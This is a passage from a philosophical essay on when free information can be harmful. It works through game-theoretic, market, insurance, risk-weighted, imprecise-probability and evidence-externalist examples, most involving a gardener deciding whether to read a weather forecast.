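The predictors in these examples have already acted. A rival may still be deciding what to do, and may decide differently after finding out what the agent knows. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, presents a game devised by Martin Osborne that shows how this can hurt. Call the players Row and Column. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left, Middle or Right, neither seeing the other's choice. The world is equally likely to be in either of two states. In one version of the game the payoffs are as follows, with Row's first in each pair:

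| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that neither player knows the state. If Row plays Bottom, Left gives Column 2, while Middle and Right each give him 1.5 on average. If Row plays Top, Left gives him 1 and the other two each average 0.75. So Column should play Left. Row's best reply is Bottom, which gives her 2 instead of 1. Bottom and Left form the game's only *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and both players get 2.

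Now suppose Column learns the state, and Row knows that he has. In state 1, Right is better for Column than Left whatever Row does, and in state 2 Middle is better than Left. Row can therefore predict that Column will never play Left. Bottom would then give her nothing, so in the new equilibrium she plays Top and gets 1. Column plays Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, and gets 1.5, which is less than he got when he didn't know the state.

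Column would like to promise Row that he will ignore what he has learned. But if she believed him and played Bottom, he could get 3 instead of 2 by breaking the promise. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, adds that Row would also prefer Column not to learn the state if she would know that he had, because she then loses 1.

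According to Wheeler, Osborne explains this by saying that someone who decides alone can always ignore extra information, whereas in a game the other players may act on the fact that she has it. The claim about deciding alone is too simple. You face the window alone, since the predictor has already acted, but you still cannot look and then choose as though you had not looked.

Seeing what a rival has done can also be harmful. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. Suppose two people each claim some slices of a cake cut into ten, and neither gets any if they claim more than ten in total. If they write their claims in secret, they may well claim five each. If the second person instead sees that the first has irrevocably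 claimed nine, the most she can get is one.

### Used cars and insurance

Information can also prevent trades that would have benefited both sides. George Akerlof's 1970 example, which Wheeler discusses, is the market for used cars. Suppose half the cars are good. A good car is worth 8 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and a bad one is worth 2 to its owner and 4 to a buyer. If nobody can tell them apart, a car is worth 5 on average to an owner and 7 to a buyer, so every car can sell for 6.

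If owners know which cars are good, they will not sell a good one for less than 8. Buyers would pay at most 7 for an average car, so good cars go unsold, while bad cars might sell for 3. Before finding out which kind they have, owners can then expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, compared with 6 if they had stayed ignorant. Dealers can solve the problem with warranties that assure buyers a car is good. Wheeler notes that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also restore the market.

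*Value of information games* mentions 1971 work on harmful public information by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who observed that news can destroy insurance if it arrives too early. Suppose two neighbours have £100 each, and a flood will wipe out the savings of exactly one of them. Each is equally likely to be the victim, and each one's utility is the square root of the pounds they end up with. On their own, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree to share whatever is left, each is certain to have £50, which has a utility of about 7.07.

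Suppose someone publishes a perfect flood forecast before the two neighbours sign their agreement to share losses. The neighbour whose house will stay dry no longer has any reason to share, so each neighbour's expected utility before the forecast falls from 7.07 to 5. The forecast costs nothing and prevents no damage, but it makes both neighbours worse off in expectation. It would have done no harm if it had been published after they signed.

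### Why secrecy helps

In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu considers a version of Osborne's game in which Column knows the state but Row wrongly believes that he does not. Row plays Bottom, as she would if he were ignorant. Column then plays Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, and gets 3 in either state. The information is now worth 1 to him, because his having it does not change what Row does.

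Row will play Bottom as long as she thinks Column is more likely than not to be ignorant. Bottom gives her 2 if he is ignorant and 0 if he is informed, while Top always gives her 1.

Secrecy changes the insurance case in the same way. A neighbour who sees the forecast privately can sign the agreement if the flood is going to hit her and refuse if it isn't. Her expected utility rises to 0.5 × 7.07 + 0.5 × 10, or about 8.54. But if the other neighbour knows she has seen it, he will take her willingness to sign as proof that his own house is safe, and he will refuse.

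A secret look would also be safe in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor had considered only what the evidential agent would do without looking, the box would very probably be full. She could look, take both boxes and expect the $991,000 that Good's proof implies. The bystander's note is different. You lose by reading it even though the psychologist doesn't know about it, because reading it stops you from choosing as she predicted.

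### What would settle the dispute

Savage's argument for free information was that someone who looks can still follow any plan that ignores what they see. Except in the fuel gauge case, where looking does physical harm, these agents would all like to follow such a plan, because they would avoid the loss by taking one opaque box, choosing the white box, playing Left or sharing the savings as though they had not looked. They can't, because either they or other people expect that they will choose differently once they know more.

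Evidential and causal theorists can agree on this and still disagree about Newcomb's problem itself. In *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, Schwarz looks for a principle that could decide between the two theories. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw, so it seems that you should take both. The general principle, which evidential theory violates, is that if you prefer one act to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it without knowing the answer.

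Arif Ahmed replies with the example of a soldier who can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. He should buy the armour. But suppose a time traveller could tell him whether he will survive. If he will die, the armour seems a waste of money, and if he will live, it seems unnecessary. So the principle would wrongly imply that he should buy drink even without hearing the answer. Schwarz is not persuaded that the soldier should buy drink once he knows the answer. If he learns that he will die and plans to go without armour, he should suspect that armour would have saved him. Schwarz expects intuitions here to divide as they do over Newcomb's problem, in which case the example does not advance the debate.

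Comparing winnings has not settled the matter either. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to end up richer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that for almost any two theories, one does better on average than the other in some cases, and describes a series of choices in which evidential theory predictably does worse.

Isaacs and Levinstein construct a more promising test, in which the agent has nothing left to decide after getting the information, so nobody can defend avoiding it as self-control. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light. The light is red with 90 per cent probability if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later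 light is red too. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

Paying cannot change how the coin landed. But if John pays, he will see red more often whatever his fate, which makes any one red light weaker evidence of torture. In a version where the two lights also differ in brightness, so that John never has the same experience twice, the probability of torture given a red light is 90 per cent if he does not pay and about 87 per cent if he does. Under evidential theory he should therefore pay, as long as he cares enough about avoiding torture, while under causal theory he should keep his dollar.

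People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, so evidential theorists can't defend paying by arguing that they end up better off. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they are sceptical of such requirements because these sometimes forbid every available act. An evidential theorist who also rejects ratifiability requirements must explain why John should spend money to weaken the evidence of a fate he cannot change.

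## Whether caution about risk or imprecise beliefs can justify refusing free information

The gardener faces no predictor and no rival, and reading the forecast does not affect the weather, so by Good's theorem he should read the forecast if he maximizes expected utility. But some philosophers and economists think a rational agent may be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. The agent might give extra weight to bad outcomes, or decline to settle on a single probability when the evidence does not support one. Either kind of caution can lead an agent to refuse free information.

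### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Expected utility theory already allows some caution. A man whose utility is the square root of his wealth will turn down a fair bet, because a loss hurts him more than an equal gain helps. In 1953, however, Maurice Allais described a pattern of preferences that no choice of utilities can explain. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a version with a hundred lottery tickets, of which the agent holds one:

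| Number on the agent's ticket | L1 pays | L2 pays | L3 pays | L4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, but L4 to L3, because neither of those is safe. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers L1 to L2 should also prefer L3 to L4. L1 and L2 pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do L3 and L4, so only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, L1 is the same as L3, and L2 is the same as L4.

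Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* allows these preferences. To value an act, we start with its worst possible utility, u₁. We then go up through the better outcomes and add each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

REU(act) = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of that improvement. For an agent with r(p) = p² who values each dollar at 1, L1 is worth 1,000 and L2 is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, while L3 is worth 12.1 and L4 is worth 20. The agent therefore prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, which are the preferences Allais described.

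### The gardener refuses the forecast

Suppose the gardener also has r(p) = p², with the same utilities as before. Without a forecast, watering gives him 6 for certain, and leaving the lawn alone is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, so he waters.

Now he considers reading the forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time.

1. After a forecast of rain, his probability of rain would be 0.8. Leaving the lawn alone would be worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, which is more than 6, so he would not water.
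2. After a dry forecast, his probability of rain would be 0.2. Leaving the lawn alone would be worth 0.2² × 10 = 0.4, so he would water and get 6.
3. Before reading, he therefore expects to get 10 with probability 0.4 (a correct forecast of rain), 6 with probability 0.5 (a dry forecast) and 0 with probability 0.1 (a mistaken forecast of rain).
4. His chance of getting at least 6 is 0.9, and his chance of getting the extra 4 is 0.4. Reading the forecast is therefore worth 0.9² × 6 + 0.4² × 4 = 0.81 × 6 + 0.16 × 4 = 5.5.

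Since 5.5 is less than 6, he should not read the forecast, and he would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid it. An agent who maximized expected utility would value the same plan at 7.

He doesn't refuse every forecast. It depends on how accurate the forecast is:

| The forecast is right | After a forecast of rain he | Reading it is worth | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | waters | 6 | 0 |
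| 80% of the time | leaves the lawn alone | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% of the time | leaves the lawn alone | 6.225 | 0.225 |
| Always | leaves the lawn alone | 7 | 1 |

The 70 per cent forecast is harmless because he would water whatever it predicted. He would rather not see a forecast that is accurate between about 77 and 87 per cent of the time, even though it is good enough for him to act on once he has read it. He would even prefer the newspaper whose printer's errors reduce the forecast's accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. By Blackwell's theorem, no expected-utility maximizer could have that preference.

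### Wakker's result

The refusal does not depend on the details of Buchak's formula. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, traced it to violations of *independence*. Under this principle, if an agent prefers B to A, replacing A with B in one part of a gamble and leaving the rest unchanged always improves the gamble for that agent.

The gardener violates independence. After a forecast of rain, he prefers leaving the lawn alone to watering it. Yet beforehand he prefers always watering, which is worth 6, to watering unless rain is forecast, which is worth 5.5. If he reads the forecast, he will carry out the second plan, because he will choose what he then prefers. If he doesn't, he will water. So he prefers not to read it.

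Wakker's argument applies to any agent who prefers B to A but prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place. Such an agent will refuse to learn whether the outcome falls in the part where the two gambles differ. For example, someone with the Allais preferences and r(p) = p² will choose L1 over L2. If she learned that her ticket was one of the first eleven, she would switch to L2, which would then be worth about 1,653. If her ticket was one of the others, both lotteries would pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to choosing L2, and she would rather not know because she prefers L1.

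Wakker thought the argument also covered violations in which the agent is indifferent at one of the two stages. But Ye points out in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that if the agent is indifferent between the two gambles beforehand, the argument shows only that she is indifferent to the information, unless we add a further assumption.

### A fault or a price worth paying

Wakker hoped his result would count in favour of independence, because he thought a good theory of rational choice should imply that free information is always welcome. He acknowledged that this might look circular. If defenders of independence answer every apparent counterexample by saying that the information was not really free, they are proposing a way to use the word "free" without giving a separate reason to accept the principle.

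Buchak defends these refusals. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that it can be rational not to look when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the benefit of evidence that is not misleading. The gardener risks being left with brown grass if the forecast wrongly predicts rain. He gives that outcome more weight than an expected-utility maximizer would, so he declines the forecast. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who hold that only expected-utility maximizers are rational, and maintains that their arguments fail.

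The refusal is still uncomfortable because the gardener knows that, whatever the forecast, reading it will leave him at least as well placed by his own later standards as he is now. He will value his position at 6.4 if he reads a forecast of rain and at 6 if he reads a dry one, but he values reading the forecast at only 5.5. Buchak's defenders can answer that his later standards apply to a different gamble. Once he has read a forecast of rain, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 10. Before he reads anything, he has only a 40 per cent chance, and his attitude to risk heavily discounts small chances of improvement.

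Buchak also suggested that someone who avoids evidence out of caution might be choosing well but inquiring badly. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree. They argue that an agent who wants only an accurate belief about some question, and is just as risk-averse about accuracy, will sometimes do better to avoid evidence too. They leave open whether this shows that avoiding evidence can be good inquiry or that this kind of caution is irrational.

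### When learning makes a belief less precise

So far the gardener has had an exact probability of rain. But suppose he had moved to a country whose climate he knew nothing about. Many philosophers think his belief should then be *imprecise*, and they represent it with a set of probabilities instead of one. When he learns something, he conditionalizes every member of the set on it.

Learning can then make a precise belief imprecise. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how they are divided between the urns. Someone will toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw a marble from it.

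Your probability that the marble is black should be exactly one half. For example, if urn X contains seven black marbles, urn Y contains three, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. The sum is the same for any other division of the black marbles. Now suppose you learn that the coin chose urn X. That urn might contain no black marbles, ten, or any number in between, so your probability of black spreads from one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. Learning that the coin chose urn Y would have had the same effect. This is *dilation*, in which a belief becomes less precise whatever one learns.

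Suppose you can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If you don't know which urn the coin chose, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so you should take it. If you do know, its expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, and what you should do depends on your rule for choosing with imprecise beliefs. Under a cautious rule called *gamma-maximin*, you choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. That is −1 for the bet and 0 for declining, so you decline.

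You can work out in advance that you will end up with 0 if you learn which urn the coin selected, and will take a bet worth 1 if you don't. So you should pay up to 1 to avoid learning it. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had published a similar case in 2008.

The same can happen in the garden if the red or green forecast card is perfectly accurate but the gardener has no idea which colour means rain. His probability of rain is 0.5 before he sees the card and ranges from 0 to 1 afterwards. If he values the bother of watering at −4, he loses nothing, because he would have watered anyway. A neighbour in the same position who values it at −6 would have left the lawn alone, which is worth 5. After seeing the card, he can guarantee only 0 by leaving the lawn alone and 4 by watering, so he waters. The card therefore leaves him 1 worse off. If he had thought each colour equally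 likely to mean rain, he would have ignored the card.

One way to avoid the problem is to change how the agent updates. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that dilation depends on the updating rule. In one of its examples, an alternative called Dempster's rule leaves the range unchanged whichever of two facts the agent learns. But updating rules can also produce the opposite effect, *contraction*, in which a belief becomes more precise whatever the agent learns, which the paper describes as just as troubling. Bradley and Steele instead keep the usual updating rule and look for a better decision rule.

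### Putting a number on the information

When a set of probabilities represents someone's beliefs, "the value of information" can mean more than one thing. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (July 2026), Iskandar distinguishes the range of values that the standard formula gives for the probabilities in the set from the value of the information to someone who follows a particular rule for choosing.

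Suppose the gardener again maximizes expected utility when he has a single probability, but now thinks only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. By the standard formula, perfect information about rain is worth 1.2 if the chance is 0.3, 2.4 if it is 0.6 and 1.8 if it is 0.7, so its value ranges from 1.2 to 2.4. The lowest value is at one end of the set of probabilities, as Iskandar proves it always is for perfect information. The highest is inside the set, at 0.6, where the choice is closest. Under gamma-maximin, the gardener can guarantee an expected utility of 6 without the information and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.2 with it, so the information is worth 1.2.

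The cautious value can also lie outside the range given by the individual probabilities. Suppose you win 1 for correctly guessing which of two states is true and lose 1 for guessing wrong, and you know nothing about which is more likely. Perfect information is worth at most 1 by the standard formula, whichever probability you use. Under gamma-maximin it is worth 2, because it raises the result you can guarantee from −1 to 1. If you could toss a coin to decide, you could guarantee an average of 0 without the information, so the information would be worth only 1.

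The difference matters in medicine, where researchers use such figures to decide which studies to fund. Iskandar examined a model of a treatment for the side effects of chemotherapy, using twelve combinations of assumptions about the evidence and mixtures of them. Perfect information was worth £329 per patient under the reference assumptions, but between £84 and £514 across all of them, and £189 under gamma-maximin. Which treatment was better also depended on the combination. An agency that required a value of £250 would approve the research if it saw only the reference figure, but refuse it under some equally defensible assumptions.

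### A rule that never requires refusal

Bradley and Steele think of a set of probabilities as a committee, in which each member assigns a single probability to each event. One member, Mrs Black, is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and another, Mr White, is sure that they are all in urn Y. Good's theorem applies to each member separately. Mrs Black would like to learn which urn the coin chose, so that she could bet if it was X and decline if it was Y. That plan is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1 for betting without knowing. Mr White would also like to learn it, because he would bet only if it was Y.

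Mrs Black wants the information only if she will be the one using it. But the committee will decide together, and if it follows gamma-maximin, she knows that it will decline the bet whichever urn the coin chose. In that case, she and Mr White should agree to avoid the information.

The members would not have to agree on this if the committee used a more permissive rule. The *non-dominated-set rule*, or NDS, permits any option unless every member thinks that some particular alternative is better. Once the committee knows which urn the coin toss selected, NDS permits it either to bet or to decline. Mrs Black therefore doesn't know, when she considers learning, what the committee will do afterwards, and learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her. Not learning is worth 1, less any payment. Bradley and Steele count one option as better than another for her only if its lowest possible value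 is above the other's highest. Neither option meets that condition, so the committee may learn or may pay not to.

Bradley and Steele prove that under NDS, learning free evidence is always permissible. After each possible result, the act that any given committee member considers best is among those the committee may choose. One possible value of learning for her is therefore the value of following her own judgement throughout, which by Good's theorem is at least as high as the value of not learning. So she can never consider not learning better in the required sense, and the committee can never be obliged to refuse the evidence.

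They conclude that we should replace the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational with a weaker one, that paying to avoid it should never be the only permissible choice. They also argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs does better. Wakker assumed that an agent can compare any two gambles. Under that assumption, an agent who violates independence must sometimes refuse free information. NDS drops this assumption, so it leaves the agent free to accept the information.

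This is a modest guarantee. In the urn case, an agent following NDS may pay almost 1.5 not to learn which urn the coin toss selected, because Mrs Black's lowest value for learning is −0.5. That is more than the bet is worth, and more than gamma-maximin would allow her to pay. The guarantee makes paying for ignorance optional, which will not satisfy someone who thinks it is always foolish.

### Committing to ignore what one learns

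None of these agents would lose anything if they could read the evidence and then act as if they hadn't. The gardener could read the forecast and water anyway, which is worth 6. The bettor could learn which urn the coin chose and bet anyway, which is worth 1 in advance, however the marbles are divided.

Ye builds a general principle on this. As in Savage's argument for free information, better evidence gives an agent more plans to choose from and removes none, so it is never worse for an agent who is certain to follow whichever available plan is best in advance. This holds for cautious agents as well as for expected-utility maximizers. But the evidence may still have no value. For the gardener with r(p) = p², the best plan with the 80 per cent forecast is still to water every day, so the forecast is worth 0 to him rather than 1.

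Iskandar proves a similar theorem for gamma-maximin. The value of information cannot be negative if the available policies include all those that ignore the signal, but it can be negative otherwise. In his example, you can bet that two switches are in the same position, winning 1 if they are and losing 1 if they aren't. The first is equally likely to be on or off, but the two might always match or always differ. Declining the bet guarantees 0. Now suppose you see the first switch and must bet when it is in one position and decline when it is in the other. You will bet half the time and might lose every bet, so you can guarantee an average of only −0.5. The information is therefore worth −0.5, but it would be worth 0 if you could decline in both cases.

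Iskandar thinks that people who use these methods to plan research can always choose a policy that ignores the evidence, because nobody has to act on an inconclusive study. That is reasonable for a health agency that can fix its policy before the results arrive. It doesn't help the bettor, because ignoring the evidence is only an option for her if she will do it. She is free to bet regardless of which urn the coin chose, but she knows that her rule will tell her to decline once she has the evidence.

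In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern offer a way to judge whether her later caution makes sense, by showing how much less accurate it can make predictions. Suppose you know that 90 per cent of days are dry, but not how the colour of a card relates to the weather. If you ignore the card and always guess "dry", you will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. If you update on it, your probability of a dry day dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the cautious policy is to guess by tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time.

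Their later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), treats caution as a game against a bookie who chooses the probabilities to hurt you. If the bookie must choose before you make your observation, it can be best to ignore what you observe. If the bookie can choose afterwards, you have to work out the cautious choice again using the new information. In the urn case, you could still expect 1 by always betting if the bookie had to arrange the marbles before the coin toss. But a bookie who could rearrange them after you learned which urn it was could fill that urn with white marbles. Nobody moves the marbles in Bradley and Steele's example, which suggests that being cautious after learning the urn is a response to a danger that doesn't exist in that case.

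### Predicting a later choice or making it now

The dispute is ultimately about how an agent should treat its own future choices. Wakker, Bradley and Steele, and Campbell-Moore and Salow all assume *sophisticated choice*, in which the agent predicts its later preferences and takes them as given. Edward McClennen defended the alternative, *resolute choice*, in which the agent adopts the best plan and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. Wakker states that his agent might like to settle her later choice in advance but has no way to do so.

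If the gardener can set a timer that waters the lawn whatever he reads, he can read the forecast safely, and both sides can agree about what he should do. They disagree when he has only his own resolve to rely on. Suppose he planned to water every day and has just read a forecast of rain. Leaving the lawn alone is now worth 6.4 to him, and watering is worth 6. A defender of resolute choice must explain why the gardener's earlier plan gives him a reason to take the option he now considers worse. The plan did protect him from a risk he didn't want to take, but he judged that risk before he read the forecast.

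If there is no such reason, he was right to predict that he would not stick to the plan, and refusing the forecast was his best choice given his attitude to risk. A critic could still object to the attitude, because it leads him to disagree with his later self even though he has only learned something true and updated correctly. To do so without assuming independence, the critic would have to show that such disagreement is a fault in itself, and not just an inconvenience for people who dislike risk.

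An experiment could at least show how people choose in such cases. Researchers could offer people with the Allais preferences a free chance to learn whether their ticket is one of the first eleven, and let half of them fix their choice of lottery beforehand. If people refused the information only when they could not fix their choice, that would suggest they predict their later choices and do not trust themselves to stick to a plan. If they accepted it either way and then kept to L1, they would be resolute, and their caution would not harm them.

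## Whether agents can rely on their later beliefs and values

If the gardener reads a forecast before deciding, he will decide using the beliefs and values he has after reading it. Good's theorem assumes he is certain that he will update his beliefs by conditionalization and that his values will stay the same. People have reason to doubt both, because they misread forecasts or overreact to them, and they sometimes find that they had overlooked a possibility or did not know what they wanted.

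### Doubting one's own reasoning

Suppose the gardener maximizes expected utility again, but reads the 80 per cent forecast half asleep. With probability m he takes it the wrong way round, so that a forecast of rain leaves him 80 per cent confident of dry weather, and a dry forecast leaves him 80 per cent confident of rain. If he gets it right, his plan is worth 7. If he gets it wrong, he will water only after a forecast of rain, which is worth 4. Looking is therefore worth

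(1 − m) × 7 + m × 4 = 7 − 3m

Watering without looking is worth 6, so he should leave the forecast unread if m is more than one third.

A careless printer who swapped "rain" and "dry" could cause just as many errors, but the gardener could allow for those. If he knew that the printer swapped the words half the time, he would water regardless of the forecast. He can't allow for his own mistakes, because whenever he makes one he is confident that he hasn't.

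| Chance of a swap | Value of the forecast if the printer makes the swaps | Value if the gardener makes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, distinguishes being certain that one will conditionalize from actually doing so. Someone who has never made a mistake in updating can still think that she might. In one example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias. She thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second has a two-thirds chance of landing heads too, and likewise for tails. A modest bet wins or loses $1, and a reckless one wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she will make a modest bet worth 33 cents on average. But she might overreact and become, say, 95 per cent confident that the second toss will match the first. She would then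 make the reckless bet, which by her current estimate loses $2 on average. (Neth has her become 90 per cent confident, but at that figure the two bets are equally good.) If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, she should not watch the first toss.

Neth argues that it is reasonable for Ann to doubt that she will conditionalize, because whether she will is an empirical question and she has evidence about it. She could have a stroke, and psychologists have found that people often neglect background rates or expect a fair coin to make up for a run of heads. A more general argument is that if Ann gave zero probability to failing to conditionalize, nothing she learned could change her mind about that as long as she did conditionalize. She would stay certain of her reasoning even after learning that she had taken a drug that impairs it.

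Neth proves that any such doubt, however small, makes free information harmful for some possible decision. Suppose there is a slight chance that a forecast of rain will leave the gardener 90 per cent confident of rain when it should leave him 80 per cent confident. Someone offers him a bet that applies only if the forecast is for rain. He wins 1.5 if it rains and loses 8.5 if it doesn't, so the bet's expected value is −0.5 at 80 per cent confidence and 0.5 at 90 per cent. He will accept it only if he looks at the forecast and overreacts, so looking can only lower his expected winnings. The proof assumes that his errors are no more likely on days when they would help him. It also applies to someone who trusts her own reasoning but is unsure whether conditionalization is the right rule.

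The theorem does not mean that people with slight doubts should usually avoid information, because few of them will be offered the particular bet that exploits their weakness. The gardener, for example, should read the forecast as long as m is below one third. But Neth discusses some everyday cases in which overreaction is a real danger. A patient may see a worrying trend in blood tests that are all in the normal range, and a teacher who knows whose essay she is marking may give too much weight to the student's last grade. Neth also mentions a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that is meant to ensure that AI agents always defer to humans and that relies on information never having negative value.

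Expected utility theory sometimes forbids free information, so Neth concludes that critics should be careful about rejecting other decision theories for doing the same. This weakens Wakker's argument, but critics can restate it for agents who are certain that they will update perfectly. Even with that certainty, the gardener with r(p) = p² refuses the 80 per cent forecast, while an expected-utility maximizer would accept it. Ann's doubts require no change to expected utility theory, because she treats her own possible mistakes as one more thing she is uncertain about and works out what she can expect from the choices she is likely to make.

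### Evidence one cannot fully identify

Under the principle that Ye calls *Value of Evidence*, agents who are certain they will respond rationally to free evidence should gather it before deciding. Ann is not certain that she will respond rationally, so she is not a counterexample. A more direct challenge comes from *evidence externalism*, the view that a person's evidence can include facts about the world outside the mind.

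Suppose you are looking at a red wall. An externalist can say that your evidence is that the wall is red, and not just that it looks red. Now suppose the wall is white but looks the same because red light is shining on it. Das argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that externalists can say either that your evidence includes the falsehood that the wall is red, or that you lack this evidence but can't tell that you lack it. In the second case, you don't know what your evidence is.

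Das has an example in which a wall may be red, made of sandalwood or both, and looks and smells the same in each case. The gardener could face a similar problem. Suppose it will rain tonight only if there are rain clouds to the west and a west wind to bring them over. He knows that at least one of these is present. The view from his window is the same in every case, because distant smoke would look just like rain clouds and his weathervane sticks at "west" when the wind is from anywhere else. On the externalist view that evidence is always true, looking out of the window has these results:

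| What is really there | Probability | What he learns by looking | His new probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain clouds and a west wind | 0.5 | There are rain clouds and a west wind | 1 |
| Rain clouds only | 0.25 | There are rain clouds | 2/3 |
| A west wind only | 0.25 | There is a west wind | 2/3 |

His new probability is above 0.6 in every row, so if he looks, he will leave the lawn alone whatever he learns, which is worth 5. If he doesn't look, he will water, which is worth 6. A free look out of the window therefore leaves him worse off by 1, even though he always conditionalizes on something true.

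Good's proof does not apply because the things the gardener might learn overlap. "There are rain clouds" and "there is a west wind" are both true when it is going to rain, so he can predict that looking will make him more confident of rain. Pettigrew shows in *The Pragmatic Value of Information* that if an agent's present beliefs are not a weighted average of the beliefs it might have after looking, there is some decision for which it should prefer not to look. The gardener's confidence in rain is 0.5 now and would be 1 or 2/3 after looking, so his present beliefs are not such an average.

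Overlapping evidence is sometimes harmless. Suppose the gardener knows that the clouds are real, so only the weathervane could mislead him, and he thinks a west wind is 50 per cent likely. If there is a west wind, he learns this and leaves the lawn alone, which is worth 10. If there isn't, he learns nothing, still thinks a west wind is 50 per cent likely and waters the lawn, which is worth 6. Looking now has an expected value of 8, the same as perfect information. Pettigrew explains that in 1989 John Geanakoplos found conditions that guarantee this kind of result. The evidence must be true, an agent who learns something must also learn that it has learned it, and two possible bodies of evidence may overlap only if one implies the other.

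In 2021, Kevin Dorst and colleagues identified exactly when free evidence is worth having for every decision. Their condition, *Total Trust*, covers any quantity the agent might estimate. If the agent supposes that its later estimate will be at least x, its present estimate under that supposition must also be at least x. The gardener with two doubtful signs fails this condition because he knows he will put the probability of rain at 2/3 or more, but still puts it at 0.5.

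### Replies on behalf of looking

One reply is that the table misdescribes the gardener's evidence. If his evidence is only how things look from the window, it is the same in all three cases, so his probability of rain should stay at 0.5 and he will water as before. Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments* supports this reply with the example of someone who would like to believe that he is popular. Salow argues that this person cannot deliberately investigate the question in a way that he expects to yield mostly favourable evidence, and that this is a strong reason to think that people can always tell what their evidence is. Salow's *Elusive Externalism* develops a compromise, on which this principle has exceptions but a rational agent can never suspect that it is one of them. Such an agent presumably could not foresee the gardener's loss, so it would have no reason to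 refuse to look.

Another reply is to change the updating rule. Schwarz, in *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality*, discusses a rule on which an agent with total evidence E conditionalizes on the fact that E is its total evidence. If the gardener's total evidence is that there are rain clouds, it follows that there is no west wind, so he should become certain that it will stay dry. He would then always make the right choice, and looking would be worth 8. But it is hard to see how he could follow this rule when the three cases look the same to him.

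Ye mentions a version by Dmitri Gallow that allows for this limitation, but does not take a stand on whether agents should adopt it. On Gallow's rule, the agent conditionalizes on the fact that it is updating on a piece of evidence, whether or not it has that evidence. If the gardener would respond to the view as though he had seen both signs in all three cases, he learns nothing about the weather from responding this way. He stays at 0.5 and waters, so looking does no harm.

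Schwarz thinks that such cases involve imperfect rationality. Everything looks the same to the gardener in all three cases, so he will presumably end up with the same belief each time, even though externalists say that his evidence differs. If he becomes certain of rain every time, he is more confident than his evidence supports in two of the three cases. He knows in advance that this may happen, so he is in much the same position as Ann.

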